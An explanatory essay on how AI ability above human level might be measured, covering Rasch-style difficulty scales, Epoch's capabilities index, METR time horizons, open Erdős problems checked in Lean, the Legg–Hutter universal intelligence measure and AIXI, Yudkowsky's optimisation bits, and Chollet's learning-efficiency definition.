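P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the Elo formula in other units, with a question in place of the opponent. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With an ability one unit higher the chance is 73%, and with three units it is 95%. Nobody can observe the ability directly, so testers infer it from the answers, and psychologists therefore call it latent. Rearranging the formula gives

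ability = difficulty + ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a tester gives three sets of 100 questions to the best person in some subject and to two AI systems. The questions within each set are equally hard.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| System X | 98 | 73 | 12 |
| System Y | 100 | 95 | 50 |

Both systems are at the 100th percentile. The tester can separate them as follows:

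1. Set the difficulty of Set A at 0. The best person answers half of it, so her ability is also 0.
2. She answers 5 of 100 questions in Set B, so its difficulty is ln(95/5), or 2.9.
3. System X answers 73 of 100 in Set B, so its ability is 2.9 + ln(73/27), or 3.9.
4. System X answers 12 of 100 in Set C, so the difficulty of that set is 3.9 + ln(88/12), or 5.9.
5. System Y answers half of Set C, so its ability is 5.9.

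No person answered any question in Set C, and its difficulty rating is based entirely on System X's results. Yet the scale puts System X 3.9 units above the best person and System Y 5.9 units above her. The two-unit gap between the systems means that System Y's odds of success on any question are about seven times System X's (e²).

System Y's lead over System X doesn't depend on how hard Set C is, because the difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts one ability from the other. The lead is 2.0 units on Set C and 1.9 on Set B. Set A can't be used to measure the lead, because System Y's perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently high ability.

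The distance from people is much less certain, because it is based on the best person's five correct answers in Set B. If she had answered two questions correctly, both systems would move up by 0.9 units, and if she had answered ten, both would move down by 0.7. To measure how far a system is ahead of people, a tester needs questions that people sometimes get right and that the system, or some weaker system, sometimes gets wrong.

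### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models, but it treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

Rasch's formula has no slope parameter, so an extra unit of ability raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so an extra point can raise the expected score a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

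According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. It links them through models tested on several of them, much as System X linked Set C to Set B. A model that scores well on an old benchmark and poorly on a new one is evidence that the new one is harder. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes in full. Where guessing would earn marks, as on a multiple-choice exam, the scores are first rescaled so that guessing earns zero, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

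The fitted numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was once defined by the freezing and boiling points of water. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. GPT-4 is near 126 on this scale, and GPT-6 Astra was at 167 in September 2026.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. Comparing them shows what a gap of several points means. The first three rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two are calculated from the formula.

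| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 167 | 98.9% | 85% |
| 172 | 99.6% | 89% |

Going from 145 to 150 on the index adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML, while going from 167 to 172 adds less than one point on ARC-AGI and about four on WeirdML. GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 on the index corresponds to odds of success about 35 times as high on ARC-AGI and about four times as high on WeirdML. A gap on the index therefore can't be converted into a single figure for how many times better one model is than another.

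Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. He argues that none of them is an interval scale of ability itself, so none can show that AI progress is speeding up or that a model is a big leap. The ECI does have equal steps in one sense, since each point multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. But equal steps in benchmark odds may not be equal steps in what a model can do for its users, so I think Lewis's objection stands.

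The index has no human scores, because its calculation estimates values only for models and benchmarks. It therefore can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is above the best person, or by how much. Anyone could put human scores into the formula, but the result would depend on the benchmark. Someone who solved 95% of ARC-AGI and scored 20% on WeirdML would have an ECI of 159 based on the first and 128 based on the second. Real people would probably produce gaps like this, because most find abstract puzzles easy and specialised science questions nearly impossible. Many AI models have had the opposite profile.

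### Rating the question instead of the answers

All the scales so far base a question's difficulty on who got it right, but difficulty could also be judged by reading the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, introduces a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It has 18 rubrics, each for judging how much a question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial navigation or natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which uses these rubrics to pick small test sets, has GPT-4o rate every question from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

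A system's score on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, as in the Rasch model. The system gets a profile of scores instead of one number. A question that nobody has solved can still have a level.

Researchers can also predict whether a system will answer a question correctly by comparing the system's profile with the question's ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that such predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That accuracy should be judged against how often the models succeeded, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. Both models also date from 2024, so the figure is little evidence of how well the method would work for systems above human level.

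Comparing a system with people requires an estimate of what share of the population can meet each level. If each level is ten times rarer than the one below, one person in ten reaches Level 1 and one in 100,000 reaches Level 5, which is about 80,000 people worldwide. Eight people would reach Level 9, and the expected number at Level 10 would be less than one. The scale could therefore describe differences among the very best people, but levels above about 9 would need a definition that doesn't depend on how many people reach them.

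If 5 is the highest rating, a hard graduate exam and a famous unsolved conjecture both get a 5, and two systems that can handle ordinary Level 5 questions get the same score. The scales are meant to avoid this ceiling, since testers can add a Level 6 without changing the levels below it. But someone has to describe what a Level 6 question demands, and the AI that rates the questions has to recognise one. GPT-4o may not rate questions reliably when they are far beyond its ability.

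### Difficulty measured in hours

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

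METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. A model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve amounts to

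P = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵏ)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of formula as before, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Hours have a true zero, unlike ECI points, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another. The hours are the time people need for the tasks, not the time a model can work, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon also doesn't measure how far a system is ahead of people, because METR's tasks are ones that people can do. A system with a 100-hour horizon may be behind a programmer who finishes more than half of her 100-hour jobs.

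Since May 2026, a notice on METR's chart has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR gives no reason beside the notice, but one may be that the test has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. If all 31 took 16 hours and *k* were 1, a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete about 25 of them and one with a 128-hour horizon about 28, so doubling the horizon would add only about three completed tasks.

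The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. METR (2026) thinks that errors in them inflate the longest horizons, and that the correct values are perhaps about 30% lower, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correct value for a measured horizon of 16 hours might therefore be about 11 hours, or as little as six and a half.

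METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, whose lengths it estimated, and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the earlier trend.

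The horizons look much shorter inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Extrapolating these rates to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, just over a twentieth of a 40-hour week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

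The two sets of numbers may both be right. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a company's research tasks depend on earlier conversations, familiar code and other people. Naam's ratios also combine two rough estimates, because the ECI has to be converted into hours first. Still, the gap is so wide that "a working week" reflects the kind of task as much as the AI's ability.

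### Problems that no person had solved

Timing people can't measure the difficulty of tasks that no one has finished. Mathematics has many such tasks, and Epoch AI has used some of them as a test since September 2026. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those catalogued by the mathematician Thomas Bloom were still open in August 2026. From these, Bloom picked the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A problem qualified only if a human solution would have deserved a place in a high-level journal.

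The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, in which a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

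Two against zero looks like thin evidence. If Astra and Sol were equally good and had solved two problems between them, both would have gone to Astra about one time in four. But Epoch AI also ran Astra repeatedly, with larger budgets and different setups:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
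| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two problems in the official run, 74 and 126. It solved both in every attempt, for less than $300, so a model of equal strength would very probably have solved at least one of them. The repeated attempts are much better evidence than the official scores that Astra is stronger than the other four. This is a real case like the invented Set C, in which questions that no person had answered distinguished two AI systems.

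The same results show that Astra solved some problems easily, solved a few only with luck and enough money, and failed in all 172 attempts on the rest. Its 3% score is therefore better understood as the share of the list it can solve at $300 a problem than as its chance of solving a typical problem. At higher budgets it solved 5 of 68, or 7%, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. As with chess programs, its ability depends on how much computation it gets.

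An AI that solves such a problem has done something nobody had done, but this may not put it above the best mathematician, because the problem may be open only because few people tried very hard to solve it. That is less likely for the problems Adamczewski and Bloom chose, most of which had received a great deal of attention. They still warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change in known methods that everybody had missed. Astra also failed on 63 of the 68 problems, as every mathematician had, and the test cannot rank it against people on those.

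The problems on the list are being solved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August. Once a solution is public, a later model may have learned it in training. Epoch AI can then drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest, but this removes the easiest problems first, and those are needed to tell the weaker systems apart.

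### One ability or several

The Rasch model assumes that a single ability determines how well a test-taker does on every question, so if one question is harder than another for one test-taker, it is harder for all of them. Long multiplication is an exception, since it is hard for people and easy for a calculator. A calculator would score far above any person on a test full of multiplication and far below on a test without it, so the margin depends on which questions are chosen.

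METR's results show that the time a task takes people does not reliably predict whether an AI system can do it. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On one set of paid software jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

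Even among METR's tasks, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If these tasks were equally difficult for GPT-5, nearly every one would have had both successful and failed attempts.

OpenAI's internal figures vary in the same way. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users, so an average would not describe any of the three well.

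A single scale can work even if abilities are somewhat uneven. The ECI predicts scores on dozens of benchmarks from one number, so models' abilities must largely rise together, and the index is useful for following progress over several years. But its agreement with METR's horizons is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the horizons are one of the benchmarks in the index. For comparing AI with people, a profile like ADeLe's seems safer. It would give a tester up to 18 answers to the question of how far a system is above the best person, and the tester would have to choose which ones matter.

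### Harder questions and someone to check them

A difficulty scale has no upper limit in principle, but each test does, so the scale's builders have to keep adding harder questions. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that got nearly everything right could not be included until someone wrote harder benchmarks.

METR needs more human working time to extend its scale to longer tasks. Timing three professionals on each of 100 tasks that take a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, would take 48,000 hours, about 24 working years. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for the long tasks in November, but the human times are then partly guesses. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it would grow from 40 hours to a full working year in less than two years, so an AI might pass some of these year-long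 tasks about as soon as the first professional had finished them.

Testers also have to know when an answer is right. Lean solves this problem for mathematics better than any tool does for other fields, because a short program can check a proof that no person could read. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem of Erdős's. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library lacked. In November, *AI #196*, part of thezvi's weekly commentary on AI, mentioned a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that report holds up, it shows that computers can check proofs far longer than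 a referee could.

Lean has a drawback, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it, so the Erdős scores may understate mathematical ability. Other tests of open problems avoid formal proofs by asking for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems don't have that form. If the object doesn't exist, the question has no answer, and one test's developers estimate that this is true of 10–40% of its problems.

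People have to grade the answers when no program can check them. The First Proof project used ten research problems that its mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three experts reviewing each submission. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's submission passed. Referees can judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but they sometimes disagree, and they have to repeat the work for every new system.

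The evidence is even thinner outside mathematics. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It warned that the benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the gain. In its November round, which included work that needs judgment, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

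METR's staff could grade those designs because they know how to build a good test and were better at it than the models. Grading a system better than its graders would be harder. If such a system designed a test whose value became clear only after a year of use, METR would have to wait a year to score the test.

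## Measures of intelligence that make no reference to people

Testers who can't find people good enough to grade a system can try a scale that makes no reference to people. Shane Legg worked on one before he co-wrote the 2023 ladder. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) objected that IQ shows only how someone compares with a group. They wanted an absolute measure for machines, because some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison group would keep changing as technology improved.

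### A score across all environments

They define intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, as a game or a maze might. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The agent's score is then

Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K(environment)) × the agent's expected reward there

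"All environments" means every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a trillion random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

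The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter want the score to favour agents that expect the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection has some force, since a good rule for choosing between explanations doesn't establish that simple tasks matter more.

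Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. In the coin game, the agent guesses how a coin will land, and the coin always lands heads. In the button game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. The third environment is chess. One agent is a simple learner, and the other is a program that can only play chess.

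| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Button game | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 12 | 0.00024 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.138** | **0.016** |

The learner wins easily, as Legg and Hutter would expect. They argue that even a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

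The learner would gain very little by mastering chess. Raising its chess reward from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.0002 to its score, while raising its coin-game reward from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.0013. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same criticism of the real measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. One hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, while the smallest chess programs take a few hundred characters. Two superhuman systems that differ only on complicated tasks would therefore have nearly identical scores.

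A simple environment isn't necessarily easy, though, because a short program can define a very hard problem. The simplest environments may therefore still reveal differences between strong systems. Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty with the example of an environment that is full of intricate patterns but easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The score also ignores how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. On this scale, a system that needs a data centre can tie with one that runs on a phone. A chess program's Elo rating, by contrast, applies to a stated amount of computing. The score does reflect how much experience an agent needs, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way.

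### The agent at the top of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he calls AIXI. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of its situation, with a starting weight of 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
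3. It works out the reward that each possible course of action would earn in each environment, and averages these rewards using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best course and starts again from step 2.

AIXI has the best average, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says "Yes" gets the note. After a few rounds any sensible player always says "Yes", but in round 13 the man shoots anyone who says it. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. AIXI would presumably die, but it would still be more intelligent by this measure, because most simple environments with the same first 12 rounds reward another "Yes".

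The scale therefore has an upper end, like the task ceiling in checkers, although no real system can reach it. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because the sum includes environments that never give any reward.

Nobody can calculate AIXI's choices or any agent's exact score, because no program can calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which is which. A tester who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500, but K might be only 90. Even if K were known, working out all the possible futures in step 3 would take too much computation to be practical.

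Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating random programs as environments, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test of this kind and ran several learning algorithms on it. Nobody seems to have a reliable score for a person. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score much better than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. If so, a system could score far above people and still be unable to do ordinary human tasks such as reading a contract.

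### AGI and ASI on one continuum

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the Legg–Hutter score to justify treating machine intelligence as a continuum. They describe AGI and ASI as separate regions of the continuum, with no exact threshold for either, and AIXI as the endpoint, which they call Universal AI. Better systems could approach AIXI from below without ever reaching it.

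They also write that their use of the score is "not literal", and they calculate no scores. That caution is necessary because their definitions of AGI and ASI depend on tasks that people do, while the score covers all computable tasks, most of which no person would care about. A system that is better at the human tasks won't necessarily score higher. They mention that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", but a strict restriction would void many of the mathematical guarantees and bring people back into the measure.

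Today's models are also hard to compare with AIXI because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, while a language model has already trained on a large part of the internet. Genewein and colleagues think a fair test would compare AIXI with a model's architecture and training method, or give AIXI the same training data. A specialised algorithm might still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, since AIXI is certain to win only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

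An approximation of AIXI improves with more computing power, which suggests a smooth path up the scale. But Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in score. Progress on particular tasks could also be uneven even if the overall score rose smoothly.

They stress that an ASI would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Some limits are physical. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a region of a given size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Other limits concern time and knowledge. An experiment on a living organism or an economy takes as long as the real process does, unless someone can simulate it precisely enough, and no system can predict well from measurements that are too crude.

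Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sets a different kind of limit. Suppose a problem involves 300 yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues caution that these worst-case limits often matter less in practice, because many real problems have shortcuts or good approximate solutions.

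Logic limits every system too. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and this also applies to an ASI. None of these limits shows where on the continuum a particular ability lies. Genewein and colleagues say that the limits don't easily settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

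### A ranking that depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, the language is a "universal Turing machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the chosen machine the reference machine.

In the three-environment example, the tester could switch to a language with a one-bit command for chess, which would make the programs for the other two games one bit longer.

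| Environment | K in the new language | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Button game | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.119** | **0.508** |

With the new reference machine, the chess program scores much higher than the other agent, though neither agent has changed. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse a ranking, unlike switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which never changes which of two days is hotter.

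Legg and Hutter knew about the problem. They argued that any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed interpreter program, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to K. An extra 200 bits hardly matters for a string with a K of a million, but the score uses K as an exponent, so 200 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless testers restrict which machines they may use.

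Hutter himself helped to show how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper's main example is a "dogmatic" reference machine, which deters an agent from trying anything new. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", one can design an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The reference machine is then chosen so that this environment has a very short program, which makes AIXI almost certain from the start that it is in that environment.

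Suppose AIXI is 99% sure that departing from a policy of doing nothing means zero reward forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, departing is worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than that from the policy. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one as long as AIXI follows the policy.

This version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's scale, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on the dogmatic machine's scale. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". They describe the machines in their examples as unnatural, so the proof shows that the ranking can be arbitrary, but it does not show that the ranking would be arbitrary for any machine a tester would choose.

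It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a standard one. That doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs in the 99% case. The standard machine also needs only a fairly short interpreter to run the dogmatic machine's programs when the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Jan Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the choice of standard machine would still be arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by working out which ones other machines imitate most easily, but proved that the calculation does not converge.

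*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a desirable property of the machine, meaning that an agent that seeks punishments the way another seeks rewards gets the opposite score. This seems sensible, but many machines could meet the condition. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer by showing that a natural class can't allow arbitrary weights on its members.

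Another reply is to agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice matters little if everyone uses the same machine and the programs that matter have short interpreters on it. This works for prediction, the paper's subject, where changing machines adds only a fixed number of errors. It is less convincing for agents, because a bad starting belief can stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. Agreeing on a machine would still make scores comparable, as Epoch AI's choice of two reference models does for its index, but a tester could not claim that the resulting order was the only correct one.

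AIXI is easier to fix than the scale. Leike and Hutter describe a variant that explores more and eventually does well on average whichever machine it starts from. But it must sometimes take actions that it predicts will probably be very damaging or dangerous.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may be more than a "theoretical nuisance", and suggest training on as much varied data as possible. That might help build a good system, but a tester still wouldn't know which scale to use.

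### Counting outcomes instead of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler measure in 2008. *Measuring Optimization Power* requires only a list of the possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them. The agent's optimisation power is

bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

If an agent gets the second best of eight possible outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good as its own is 2/8, which is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves that share, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

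A percentile counts the people who do worse than the system, while this measure counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the system's. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers and two AI systems each try to plan the shortest route for a van that must visit ten addresses and return to its depot. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and each has the same length as its reverse. A system's percentile depends on how many drivers planned longer routes, while this measure depends on how many of the possible orders are at least as short as the system's.

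| Planner | Orders at least as short | Bits | Percentile among the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median driver | 113,400 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Best driver | 3,544 | 10.0 | 99.9 |
| System A | 110 | 15.0 | 100 |
| System B | 2 | 20.8 | 100 |

The two systems tie on percentile, but System A is 5 bits above the best driver and System B is nearly 11 bits above. The calculation of a system's bits doesn't use any driver's result. System B has found the shortest route, which scores 20.8 bits, the maximum for this problem.

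Those bits don't show how much petrol System B saves. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes, the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same credit whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Percentiles have the same weakness. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries using the values of the outcomes instead, but then adding one terrible outcome that would never happen can make the result arbitrarily low.

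The number of bits also depends on which outcomes the tester counts. If the list included routes that visit an address twice, the same route would get more bits. Testers can replace the plain count with the probability of doing equally well by default, but then they must decide what would happen by default. Getting a taco, for example, can take much less optimisation in Berkeley than in a desert.

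Comparing different tasks is harder still. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered two ways to produce ten million binary digits. Making all the digits identical scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings qualify. Making them play as a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but it is much harder than making them identical, which takes a few lines of code. In another comment, an AI that wants only to stop a coin from landing heads scores less than 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and searches the universe to make sure it's gone.

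Yudkowsky replied to the song example that identical digits really would be the harder target for someone guessing at random, and that people find it easy only because they see the solution at once. He also said he would define intelligence as efficient optimisation across many areas, not as bits in any one area. That answers the objection, but testers still have to find a way to combine the areas. Bits are therefore most useful for measuring a margin on a single task with a known list of outcomes, such as the delivery problem.

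### Grading how fast a system learns

"On the Measure of Intelligence", a 2019 paper by François Chollet, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, adjusted for how much the new tasks differ from what it has seen. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce high skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

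Measuring how much practice a system needs to learn a task could extend above human level, because a system might need half as much practice as the best human learner, or a hundredth. These ratios are meaningful because practice has a true zero. When a system succeeds at its first attempt, the task can no longer measure its learning, and testers need harder tasks.

Chollet keeps people as his reference. No system can learn every possible task efficiently, because the assumptions that help with some tasks hurt with others, so a measure of intelligence has to specify its range of tasks. He thinks the human range is the one we can meaningfully study, since people can't recognise or test a kind of intelligence that has nothing in common with their own. He also wants tests to assume only the basic knowledge that people have, such as how to count and that objects persist, so that a system can't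 score higher by starting with more knowledge. On this view, Legg and Hutter were mistaken to try to cover all computable tasks.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) agree that learning matters more than existing skill, but reject using people as the reference point. They argue that people seem to have general intelligence only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but ordinary computers play far better, and people can't match bats at finding their way by echo.

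Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. Their metric is the speed of adaptation to new tasks. That isn't quite the same as Chollet's efficiency, as an invented board game shows:

| Learner | Games needed to play at club standard | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
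| Person | 500 | 250 hours |
| System A, practising against itself | 5,000,000 | 1 hour |
| System B, playing people | 50 | 25 hours |

System A is the best learner and the person is the worst when we measure the time each one takes. When we measure the experience each one needs, System B is the best and System A is far behind the person. The difference matters most for tasks that nobody can simulate. A system that needs five million attempts could learn the board game in a morning, but it could never learn to negotiate with real clients that way.

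The action counts from ARC-AGI-3 are closer to Chollet's measure, because they show how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar environment. But testers can seldom be sure how unfamiliar a task is to a model trained on much of the internet, and a model that has seen something similar will look like a fast learner.

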